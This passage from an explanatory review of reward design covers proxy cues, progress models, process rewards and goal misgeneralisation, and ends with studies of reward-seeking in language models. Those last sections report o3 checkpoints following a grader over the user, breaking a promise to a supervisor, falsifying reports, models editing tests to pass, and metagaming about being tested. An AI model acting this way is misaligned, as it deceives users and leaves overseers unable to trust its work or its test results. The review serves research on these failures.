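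In the formula, φ(w̃) is the behaviour the designer expected or saw, so it depends on the designer's algorithm. For example, suppose a designer uses a learner with γ = 0.5 to test the beeper that gives 1 point for each step forward and nothing for a step back, with a prize worth 1. The learner walks to the prize, and the designer is satisfied. A second learner that assumes the designer used γ = 0.9 would calculate that the beeper leads to shuttling back and forth, and conclude that the designer wanted this.

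Published rewards have serious faults as well. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. At least 13 added shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane. For nine of the papers, they could compare a drive that crashes halfway to the destination with leaving the car parked, and seven of those nine rewards scored the crash higher. They also calculated how many kilometres per crash a car must average for each reward to score driving above staying parked. Even under the strictest reward, driving would score higher for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- to 17-year-olds.

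All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably, so these rewards should not be read as their designers' opinions about crashes. A large crash penalty can teach a learner early in training never to move, which gives a designer a reason to keep the penalty small during training. Knox and colleagues also found no blatant loopholes in the driving behaviour, and suggest that trial and error would have removed them. This is close to the assumption in inverse reward design that a reward works acceptably where its designer tested it, but its values for other situations are weak evidence of what the designer intended.

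A designer may include a distance term simply to get learning started, without caring about distance at all. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports on simulated people learning to point at targets and press buttons. In the button task, learners succeeded less than 25% of the time without either a distance term or a completion bonus. With only the bonus and a penalty for effort, the simulated arm didn't start moving.

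*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the designer differently. It treats the proxy as a random approximation of the true reward, independent of the environment once the true reward is known. That fits a designer who writes a reward without testing it. The experts in both studies tested and revised their rewards, which favours the inverse reward design model but also means that the details of their tests matter.

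Given this evidence of error, the learner could trust the designer less by lowering β. In the corridor with the hole, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises from 0.1% to 17% the probability that the designer wants the learner to keep away from the prize. The learner becomes less overconfident but also learns less from the cue. And β describes random errors, not systematic ones such as ranking states without adding up their rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic errors as future work.

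Designers can also check a reward before using it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's preferences. The measure's reliability depends on how accurately the person states those preferences.

### Does the designer mean to teach?

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer chose a reward that would work for a learner they expected to follow it literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to language, where listeners take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said it. The inference goes wrong if the speaker didn't choose words that carefully.

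A *literal* human simply pursues a goal, while a *pedagogic* human acts to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a literal human for a pedagogic one or the reverse. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the human is pedagogic. If somebody crosses a lawn when a path would have been just as quick, a pedagogic robot infers that they are deliberately showing that walking on grass is fine. If they take the path, it concludes fairly confidently that grass is forbidden, although a literal human might have taken the path by chance.

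Write U(H, R) for the payoff that human and robot share, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the human it assumes. The middle one holds because the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. So a robot that mistakes a literal human for a pedagogic one never does better than a robot that makes the opposite mistake, and it usually does worse.

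In an experiment, 60 people walked through grids in which some colours of tile lost points. In half the conditions they were asked to score points for themselves, and in the other half they were told that a learner would watch. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot worked out the dangerous colours slightly more often than the pedagogic one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that people taught inconsistently. The literal model described 30% of the would-be teachers better than the pedagogic one did. Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help.

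This result comes from demonstrations, so it doesn't transfer directly to written rewards. Still, an expert who ranks states from good to bad isn't choosing rewards for how they will affect a learner that adds them up. A learner that assumes the expert did so may read intentions into numbers the expert picked loosely.

### Rewards that programs write

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used programs to write rewards. *RDA* (2026) adapts Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward to this setting. The designer gives an instruction, for example in text or video, and the system looks for a reward whose trained policy best matches it. The instruction states the designer's intention separately from the reward, but it can be incomplete too. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt to an AI agent as the proxy and everything the user meant, including requirements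 they took for granted, as the true reward.

Language models can also translate between rewards and descriptions. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses them to explain an expert's behaviour as reward code, which people can then read and check. *RF-Agent* (2026) has a language model write a reward from a design idea, then reread the finished code and summarise the idea again, in case the code no longer matches the original idea. This is close to inferring intent from reward code, but the intent is that of the model that wrote the code. Neither system starts from a person's reward and works out what that person would have wanted in a place they never tested.

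Inferring the designer's intention is still necessary when automated search tunes the reward. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), search algorithms tuned twelve settings of a reward for satisfying simulated needs, and the researchers chose the best result. They then added a free action, absent during the search, that reset the needs. Learners trained with the chosen reward did worse than learners rewarded only for the task. The search had selected a reward that worked in training, as a good human designer would, but like the cue in the corridor, that reward carried no information about a shortcut that was absent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, advises against trusting a new reward even after extensive testing.

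## Learned estimates of progress in robots and language models

It's easy to write a formula for distance in a corridor, but hard to write one for progress in folding a shirt or solving an equation. For such tasks, engineers now often train a *progress model*, which estimates from camera images or text how far the task has advanced. The designer then chooses examples and labels instead of a formula, and the model may learn something from them that the designer didn't intend.

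### Elapsed time as a label

The easiest progress label to obtain is elapsed time. A recording of a successful attempt ends with the task complete, so a late frame probably shows the robot closer to its goal than an early one. Lee and colleagues used this idea in 2021. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes their method as training a network to assign each frame of a demonstration a proximity that decays exponentially with the time remaining. The robot's reward for each move is the change in proximity. With a decay of 0.9 per step, proximity is 0.35 ten steps from the end and 0.81 two steps from the end.

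The network's estimates could be far too high in situations that no demonstration covers. Lee and colleagues therefore train it to assign values near zero to states the robot reaches in its own attempts. This discourages the robot from leaving the demonstrated route, even when a better one exists. Suppose the demonstrator needed ten steps because of a clumsy controller, and the robot finds a shortcut from the start. The network estimates a proximity near zero for the first state on the shortcut, so the robot loses about 0.35 by entering it.

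Many newer progress models are vision-language models, which take both images and text, such as "open the middle drawer". *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts progress models by their output. Most give a score for the current situation, such as a percentage complete or a probability of success. Some estimate the change between two images, which suits reinforcement learning, but the errors can build up when a robot adds many changes together. Others only rank images or recordings. Rankings are easier to get right than exact scores, but an engineer has to convert them into rewards.

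Some of these systems need no training of their own. TOPReward prompts an existing vision-language model to judge whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. Zhang and colleagues caution that such scores aren't calibrated measures of progress.

### When later isn't closer

When a robot retries a grasp, gets stuck, or recovers from a mistake, labels based on elapsed time count that time as progress, as Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProcVLM*. They use a vision-language model to split each recording into subtasks, and they limit how much a subtask's duration affects its share of the progress. If one of four subtasks takes 55% of the time because the gripper keeps slipping, and the other three take 15% each, their formula gives the slow subtask 36% of the progress instead of 55%.

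Within a subtask, the formula assigns the most progress to the moments when the picture changes most. The labels still never go down, so if the robot drops a cup, the fall counts as progress.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also trains on recordings in which progress stalls or reverses. If a robot drops a cup it is carrying to a shelf, nobody can say exactly what percentage of the task remains done, but the robot is clearly further from finishing than it was just before. The labels for such events therefore only rank moments by progress. During training, the model is penalized unless it scores the moments after the drop lower than both the moment before the drop and the moment when the robot has recovered the cup.

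Nie and colleagues tested these labels on four simulated tasks and measured the average success rate during training. Robots averaged 19.6% with a model trained on elapsed time alone and 36.7% with one also trained on the comparisons. Adding judgements about which of two whole recordings was better didn't help (19.4%), presumably because they don't show when progress was lost.

A model trained further on comparisons alone gave almost the same score to every frame of a recording, with an average range of only 0.002, so the robot got almost no reward from it. The time labels set the scale of the scores. In held-out recordings where the robot lost progress and never recovered it, even the combined model satisfied only about 54% of the comparisons, compared with 42% for time labels alone.

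To turn the scores into rewards, Nie and colleagues keep the environment's reward for completing the task and add γp′ − p, where p and p′ are successive estimates of progress. This is the potential-based form, so errors in the estimates shouldn't change which policy is best.

On 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, this raised the average success rate from 44.4% with the completion reward alone to 62.5%. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, it rose from 23.3% to 60.0% on three tasks such as inserting a plug, and from 66.7% to 90.0% on three easier ones.

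*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a robot only for new progress. Its model compares the robot's last few frames with short clips from a single successful demonstration. The robot gets 1 point if the best match has high confidence and lies further along the demonstration than any earlier match, and nothing otherwise. It therefore can't earn more by going back and forth.

However, the robot loses no reward for undoing work, and it earns the same reward for an advance of any size. It may therefore earn less if it finds a faster way to do the job. For example, a robot that matches the 5th to 15th clips in turn gets ten points after the 5th, while one that jumps straight from the 5th to the 15th gets one.

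Yang and colleagues also used progress models to score one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth, giving a point whenever a model's estimate reached a new high. With four existing models, including Robo-Dopamine, the failed attempt earned between 82% and 97% as much as the successful one. With their own model it earned 50% as much, but when they removed the model's confidence requirement, it earned 89% more. The comparison used only one pair of recordings, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

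### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a robot learns from a model that overrates some failures. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before fine-tuning, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed to open the middle drawer far enough and pulled the upper one further out.

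Luo and colleagues fine-tuned this policy on different rewards, with 5,040 attempts in each training run. Some runs used rewards from Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames, or from RoboReward-8B, which gives a score from 1 to 5. For comparison, other runs used the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

| Reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
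|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point rise is well within the margin of error, so the completion signal raised only success. The training method that Robometer's developers recommend, which adds a reward for estimated progress at every step, also raised both outcomes. That method ends an attempt once Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 60%. In a related set of drawer attempts, this rule would have stopped 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the successes.

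The effect carried over to a physical robot arm. Luo and colleagues tested policies trained in simulation, running 120 attempts with the initial policy and 120 for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of attempts with the initial policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the completion signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards' wrong-drawer rates is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points.

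An engineer who only watched the success rate would think that training on Robometer had worked. Testing Robometer's accuracy beforehand wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure by the initial policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely above chance. The overall figure was high because most failures barely moved any drawer, which made them easy to recognise.

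This could happen even if opening the wrong drawer earned less reward on average than opening the right one. Fine-tuning of this kind can include a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the initial policy. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts.

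Robometer's scores for the initial policy averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all attempts, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. As a rough illustration, suppose every attempt gets the average score for its kind and β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Average score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.64 | 17.2% | 29.7% |
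| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Other failures | 0.18 | 68.7% | 47.3% |

As training proceeds, opening either the right or the wrong drawer replaces attempts that achieve very little, so a cue can rank the right drawer above the wrong one and still make opening the wrong one more common. The best-policy standard doesn't cover such changes during training. With a much smaller β, the highest-scoring attempts dominate. In some of the other experiments, which only let the robot choose among 24 fixed noise patterns for generating its movements, those attempts were failures that opened the wrong drawer, and the robot succeeded less often.

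### Checking the model before training

The same reasoning gives engineers a test they can run before training. They run the initial policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score every attempt with the progress model. The test predicts trouble if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they could replace. It took 120 to 512 attempts in Luo and colleagues' studies.

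The test was also tried on a second task, in which a robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring another cube. The robot chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks replaced correct ones. In one arrangement, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, and the test predicted that wrong stacks would increase. Training raised them from 20% to 69%. In the other two arrangements, the test predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. The test's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training.

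The test depends on somebody having thought of the failure beforehand. Pulling the wrong drawer is an obvious mistake to look for, but a robot might find another way of looking successful. If the engineer grouped those attempts under "other failures", the low scores of the other attempts in the group would hide their high scores in the average.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the frames again and scored them with Robometer. Pulling the upper drawer then added nothing to the score. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, similar to the results with the completion signal. A simpler rule, which gave a score of zero whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. The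 fix needs a simulator during training, and it wouldn't catch a robot that handles the right object in the wrong way.

### Adding up the steps of an argument

Language models can get a similar cue when they solve a mathematics problem. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, while a *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning. The usual return adds these scores, which rewards the language model for writing more steps. Suppose a sound six-step solution scores 0.8 per step, for a total of 4.8. Adding four harmless remarks that score 0.5 each raises the total to 6.8 without improving the answer. If the solution's score is instead its lowest step score, the same remarks reduce it from 0.8 to 0.5.

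Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, show how this affected a real training example. The solution had three steps of planning, followed by six steps of calculation with several errors. The step scores were

0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32.

Without discounting, training credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. The three planning steps get 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, so they become more likely. All six calculation steps get negative totals, including the correct one that scored 0.90. Stopping after the plan would have given a total of 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt. A model trained this way learned to plan without solving the problem.

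Under the minimum rule, every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, here −0.70, and later steps get zero. Cheng and colleagues use a smoother version that weights low scores more heavily. In this example, this version made every step less likely, with the largest reduction at the first error.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, in several ways. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. With the minimum rule, the model's best version reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on correct answers alone. Runs with step scores also needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

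The minimum rule removes the reward for padding, because an extra step can never raise the minimum, but it also doesn't reward the model for continuing to an answer. At training step 270, the model began to produce replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model gives such replies high scores because it processes text from left to right and can't detect that no solution will follow. They saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone.

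Adding outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems prevented this in the main experiment and raised the average to 53.3%. Almost all of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23. Without it, the averages are 46.0% for the combination, 45.4% for step scores and 45.3% for outcome rewards, so the better reason to include some known answers is to keep training stable. They don't always keep it stable, however, and in another run with the step rewards doubled, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

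### Progress as a change in the chance of success

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) scored each step of a model's solution by how much it changed the chance of reaching the right answer, because a step can look correct without helping to solve the problem. They estimated this chance for a separate policy, the *prover*, that continues the solution from that point. A step that raises the prover's chance from 0.2 to 0.4 scores 0.2. A step that only restates the question leaves the chance unchanged and scores 0. The scores for a whole solution add up to the final chance minus the initial one, however many steps the model takes.

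They also report that when the reward was the chance of solving the problem, estimated with a strong prover, the language model learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve the problem after any number of rephrasings, so each one gets a high score. Similarly, a robot rewarded for closeness can get more reward by staying near the goal.

The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. One way to make a stronger prover is to give the original model K attempts and keep the best. If the model succeeds with probability p and always recognises a right answer, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a good step raises p from 0.2 to 0.4. With four attempts, the prover's chance rises from 0.59 to 0.87, and this gain of 0.28 is a clearer signal than the original model's gain of 0.2. With 32 attempts, the prover's chance is above 0.999 even before the step,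 so the step adds less than 0.001. A very weak prover nearly always fails, so its success rate doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones either.

Setlur and colleagues added these changes to the outcome reward. Training Google's Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters with the combined reward gave accuracy more than 7% higher than training with outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy about six times as fast.

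This didn't become the standard way to train language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its attempts to use process reward models had been unsuccessful, and it trained its R1 model with rewards for verifiable answers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, still list progress rewards as one form of shaping, but they say it is common to give a single reward at the end of a response. They warn that every extra shaping term gives a model something else to exploit.

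### Letting a language model write the cue

A language model can also write a proximity cue as program code. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write such cues for a set of grid puzzles. In DoorKey-8×8, the learner has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Learners rewarded only for reaching the goal succeeded 2.3% of the time. With a reward that the language model wrote in one attempt, the average success rate rose to 58.3%, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 47 percentage points. In two easier puzzles, learners did worse with the model's rewards than without them.

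One faulty reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the learner walked in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. With γ = 0.99, alternating steps and turns is worth about 1 over a long episode, roughly the puzzle's maximum reward for reaching the goal. Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*. The other common fault was misreading the puzzle's programming interface, such as using the wrong numbers for actions. This stopped when the prompt described the interface completely. In rare cases the bonus was too small to help.

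Wang and colleagues then had the language model revise its code after short training runs. An automatic check flagged signs of trouble, such as high reward with little success. Average success in DoorKey-8×8 rose to 97.6%, close to the 100% achieved with a human-written reward.

It's less clear that the diagnosis was responsible. When the language model got only the training results and a request to improve the reward, the success rate was 68.6%. Adding a general list of common mistakes, without a diagnosis of the current reward, raised it to 87.6%. A stricter comparison included the same list and a full description of the interface in the prompt for a single attempt. Across two puzzles and three language models, none of the six differences between revising the reward and not revising it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

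A useful cue can also set off the flooding alarm, because it can produce high reward and little success early in training, before the learner has worked out how to finish. In one puzzle, removing the alarm raised success from 71% to 100%, though with only three runs of each version.

### Comparing gains with exploitation

Results for the same progress model can differ greatly between tests. The table compares training with Robometer to training on task completion alone. The drawer results come from Luo and colleagues, and the rest come from Nie and colleagues.

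| Tasks | Difference in success (percentage points) | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drawer | −3.7 | 9.2 points more wrong-drawer failures |
| LIBERO-Spatial | −2.8 | Not reported |
| LIBERO-Goal | −9.9 | Not reported |
| LIBERO-Object | +13.2 | Not reported |
| LIBERO-10 | +14.0 | Not reported |
| Real insertion tasks | +14.5 | Not reported |
| Other real tasks | +15.0 | Not reported |

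In the drawer experiment, Robometer's score replaced the completion reward, while Nie and colleagues added progress estimates to it. That may explain some of the difference, but Robometer also lowered average success in two of the LIBERO groups, where a completion reward was present. Keeping the true reward therefore didn't guarantee faster learning within a limited training time.

The blank results for exploitation don't mean that none occurred. Nie and colleagues measured only success, and Luo and colleagues showed that success and a particular kind of failure can rise together. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 150 methods of judging robots' behaviour and found three ways researchers test those methods: agreement with human labels, the performance of robots trained on the scores, and behaviour under reward hacking. On the drawer task, Robometer separated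 successes from failures well and improved the robot's performance, but only a separate count of wrong-drawer failures revealed what else the robot had learned.

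## Following the cue or the grader instead of the goal

An engineer can count how often a robot opens the wrong drawer, because the right drawer is there for comparison. But in some training environments, following the cue and pursuing the goal always lead to the same actions, so an engineer can't tell from the learner's behaviour in training which of the two it has learned.

### The coin at the end of the level

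In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of each level and tries to get a coin while dodging enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Getting the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points, so the reward matched the goal. But in every level, moving right also meant getting closer to the coin, which made the direction a perfect proximity cue, although nobody had designed it as one.

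Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The program still dodged enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that in a new setting the learner keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This isn't reward hacking, because the program did badly even on the reward it was trained with.

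The program still got many of the coins because they lay in its path. When *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the experiment, the trained program got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline program got it in 55.50%, so the result is little evidence that the trained program had partly learned the goal. The small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by counting how often a program would touch a coin it couldn't see. Their program missed the coin less often than one that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

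### Moving the goal or removing the cue

The rules "go right" and "get the coin" require the same actions in every training level, so adding more such levels wouldn't show which one an agent had learned. One level with the coin somewhere else is enough to tell them apart, because the rules then lead to different places. Moving right meets the best-policy standard for faithful cues in all the training levels, so a useful test needs a level where it doesn't.

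An experimenter can also remove the cue and see whether the learner still heads for the goal. The result is harder to interpret if the learner needs the cue to find its way. If the battery in the corridor's beeper dies and the learner stops in cell 3, it may have been pursuing only the beeps, or it may have been pursuing the prize and needed the beeps to find it. Moving a visible goal while leaving the cue in place avoids this problem.

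Each test rules out only some explanations. After the coin had moved, the program might have been heading right or heading for the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the program reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin experiment as its example of goal misgeneralisation and describes the program as navigating to the coin's original location. That isn't quite right, since the program didn't stop there when it could go further.

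The program had one part that chose actions and another that estimated the value of each state. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They peaked just before the wall, even while the part that chose actions was steering the program through it. The two parts had learned different cues, so someone who inferred the program's goal from its value estimates would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

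In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a program only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. They then reversed the proportions, which made half the keys useless. The program went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and sometimes it even tried to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Picking up a key had always brought it one step closer to a reward, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that such a frequent signal is easier to learn from than the rarer reward it leads to.

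Some tests of what a program has learned have no right answer. A program trained to reach a yellow line in a maze, when later offered a yellow gem and a red line, chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake if the designer cared about shape but not if the designer cared about colour, and the training reward is consistent with either.

### How many exceptions training needs

The obvious fix is to include training levels where following the cue does not lead to the goal. In CoinRun, the program's behaviour improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for a program to learn to find them anywhere. But in a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before their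 program stopped relying on it.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few levels where the proxy fails may not be enough to teach the true goal. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if the best policy for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, so such levels give the learner no reason to stop pursuing the proxy. Suppose that the coin is worth 1, that 1% of levels have a moved coin, and that training stops once the learner's average is within 0.02 of the best possible. A learner that always ignores the coin loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can stop without correcting it. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Training may still find the right goal, as it mostly did when 2% of the coins were moved.

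Their remedy is to choose training levels by *regret*, the gap between the learner's reward in a level and the best policy's reward there. If the learner ignores the coin, its regret is highest in levels where the coin has moved, so it trains on more of those until it learns to go for the coin. Because the learner can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level. A learner whose worst regret is within 0.02 of that minimum therefore gets at most 0.02 less reward than the best policy in any level, however rare the level was in training.

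In experiments with small grid mazes, regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced learners that pursued the wrong goal. The guarantee also assumes that the designer can generate the unusual levels and reward the learner correctly in them. A designer who never thought of a hole in the corridor may fail to do either.

### Learners that model their grader

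More varied levels don't help with a learner that pursues whatever its *grader* rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the learner's output, such as a set of tests for a computer program. It rewards getting the coin wherever the designer puts it, so this learner gets the coin just as a learner pursuing the intended goal would.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this *reward-seeking*. The study defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Graders here also include those used only for testing and monitors that check a model after its release.

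A learner can exploit a flawed reward without knowing that a reward function exists. The bicycle that rode in circles did so only because circling had been rewarded. A language model can similarly pick up a habit of marking difficult tests as "skip". A model with only this habit might keep skipping tests even after learning that skips now count as failures, while a reward-seeking model would look for another way to score. The boundary between the two isn't sharp, because models can be more or less aware of how they are graded.

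Højmark and colleagues give a clear example from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request described a grader that rewarded even ones. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from late in training followed the grader instead of the user. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often this behavior occurs.

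Their definition doesn't specify why a model seeks approval. A model might value approval for its own sake or use it to protect another aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Both kinds of model look alike while a grader is present, but a model with another aim has no reason to keep pleasing a grader that no longer affects that aim.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To test for reward-seeking, an experimenter has to change what the model believes the grader rewards, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. Stating a new preference in the prompt isn't reliable, because the model may not believe it, or may recognise the test and try to guess the desired answer. In one case, a model decided to side with users over the grader because it thought graders would reward that.

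Højmark and colleagues instead trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards double quotation marks in program code while users prefer single ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. The documents describe these preferences but never show a model acting on them, so the copies have no examples to imitate.

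If R is the share of programs that use double quotation marks, the measure of reward-seeking is

R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double).

If the two shares are 70% and 30%, the model's behaviour shifts towards the grader by 40 percentage points. A model that always chooses double quotation marks, regardless of the grader, scores zero.

The second party is essential because, without it, a model's compliance doesn't show whom it is trying to please. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. Similarly, a model that learns only what the grader rewards may reasonably infer that users want it too.

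They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, with one version trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. This may be because the original model already leaned that way and this version had learned its role least well. Even so, a small shift towards the grader is weak evidence that a model is trying to please it.

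### A promise to the supervisor

The most striking results come from a programming task that the model can complete only with a particular editing tool. The tool requires administrator rights, and to get them the model has to promise its supervisor never to use the tool. Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late checkpoint of o3, both from capabilities-focused training that included no safety training. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise, based on about 300 attempts per figure.

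| What the documents say | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. The documents changed the odds of breaking the promise by a factor of two early in training and by a factor of almost 70 later.

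The late checkpoint mostly kept its promise only when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents described the leadership as having the opposite preference. A model that followed the leadership would show the reverse pattern, and one that valued its promises for their own sake would rarely break them in either case. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. In a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, the documents again affected the early checkpoint a little and the late one a lot.

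Højmark and colleagues also measured coding style on 14 sets of tasks at four stages of training. On average, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, the leadership and European Union law. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. On a set of ethical dilemmas, however, they estimated only a 17% probability that the model's preference for the grader over users had grown.

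Better recall of the documents could account for part of the increase between the early and late checkpoints, since the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims more often in its reasoning. The overall increase remained when Højmark and colleagues kept only the answers that recalled the claims correctly. But this left very few answers from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% on each of ten of the task sets, so it doesn't rule out better recall as a partial cause. The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and none of these checkpoints is the o3 that OpenAI released.

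A separate comparison suggests that reward-seeking might arise when models learn to cheat during training. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks where they could succeed by editing the tests, and both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues then compared the original and trained versions of each model, measuring how far their choice between two ways of building a list followed the grader. The average shift towards the grader rose from 33 points in the original to 86 in the trained version for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

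The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of cheating wouldn't explain why coding style also followed the grader. Training that rewards exploits seems to have made these models more reward-seeking in general. The effect was much smaller in Kimi, which Redwood thought had absorbed the training less strongly. Documents about OpenAI's leadership may also have less influence on a model from another company.

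### Metagaming

Models sometimes discuss their graders in their written reasoning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI's alignment research blog, March 2026) describes how this changed during o3's training. The term *metagaming* comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. For a model, Schoen and Nitishinskaya define it as "reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative of the scenario".

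A model that works out what the grader rewards but then does what the user asked is metagaming without seeking reward. If the task itself describes the grader, a model can seek reward without metagaming.

During capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of engineering skill, that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because in a test where the model could falsify logs, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

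Schoen and Nitishinskaya then compared the last checkpoint from this training with the released o3, which had also had safety training.

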